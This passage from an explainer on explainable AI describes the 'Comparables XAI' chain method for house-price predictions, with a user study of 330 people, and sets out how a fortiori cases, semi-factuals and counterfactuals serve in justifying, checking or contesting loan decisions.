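*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) joins real and hypothetical cases in a chain. The idea comes from property valuers, who estimate a house's price from the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust for the differences. The system starts with a real house and changes its features until they match those of the house being valued. It uses the AI model to estimate how much each change should alter the price.

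One of their examples starts with a house that sold for $600,000:

| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to the city centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The totals are rounded.) A second comparable, adjusted the same way, gives $662,300. The system averages the two estimates, with more weight on the more similar house, and gets $620,200.

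Laying out the steps makes them easy to question. A user might ask why being 0.05 miles closer to the centre is worth $44,800. The chain also only approximates the model. The model's predictions for the first comparable and the house in question differ by $49,800, but the steps add up to a fall of only about $29,300. Zhang and colleagues train the chain to follow the model's predictions, but also to change few features per step, change each feature only once and keep the steps fairly even. These extra requirements make the chain easier to read but less faithful to the model.

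A similar chain could link the refused loan applicant to C, who got the same loan of 20 with an income of 55 and six years in the job. Lowering C's income to 40 reduces the score from 45 to 30, which is still high enough for approval. Reducing the years to two then lowers the score to 10, a refusal, so years in the job seem decisive. But if the years change first, the score is 25, still an approval, and the drop in income then causes the refusal. The order of the steps can therefore determine which feature seems responsible for the refusal.

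#### Did the chains help?

Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries. Everyone saw real examples, either alone or with one of three additions: a linear formula fitted to the examples, a single set of linear adjustments, or the step-by-step chain. Participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value.

With the chains, people gave narrower ranges than with the other displays, and the midpoints were significantly closer to the true values. A measure that combined accuracy and precision also improved, so the narrower ranges were not merely a sign of overconfidence. The formula and the linear adjustments did not clearly improve on the examples alone. Two or three examples worked best, and errors rose again with four. People did not find the chains significantly easier to use.

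The better estimates do not prove that people understood the model better. As in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, people may have stayed close to the system's estimate, which was more accurate with the chains in computer tests. In an earlier study with 25 people, one participant would check that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then follow the system's price. Some others found the full chain overwhelming, though being able to keep the steps hidden helped.

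Five property professionals also reviewed the system. They liked changing one feature at a time, which resembles their own work. But one warned that the houses in the middle of the chain have no real market prices, so relying on them could add uncertainty.

### Justifying, checking, contesting and changing a decision

The bank can best justify refusing the loan with an a fortiori case such as F, who earned £4,000 more than the applicant, asked for the same loan and was also refused. A loan officer who wants to check the decision needs evidence that could count against it. A fortiori cases and semi-factuals always match the model's decision, so an NLN and a NUN, shown with their recorded outcomes and distances, are more useful. A chain lets the officer inspect each adjustment behind a price or other numerical prediction.

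Someone contesting a decision can reverse the a fortiori argument by citing a person with a weaker application who succeeded. For example, A could cite E, the doubtful approval from the earlier sections, who earned slightly less and was otherwise identical. The bank would then have to give a reason for treating them differently. A semi-factual would be a poor substitute because it supports the decision A wants to challenge.

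The best form of explanation for changing an outcome depends on the decision. B already has his loan, so a semi-factual can show him how much more he could borrow. The refused applicant needs a counterfactual, but a semi-factual can also keep him from wasting effort. The bank could tell him that it would approve a loan of £17,500, but that a raise to £44,000 would not get him the full £20,000.
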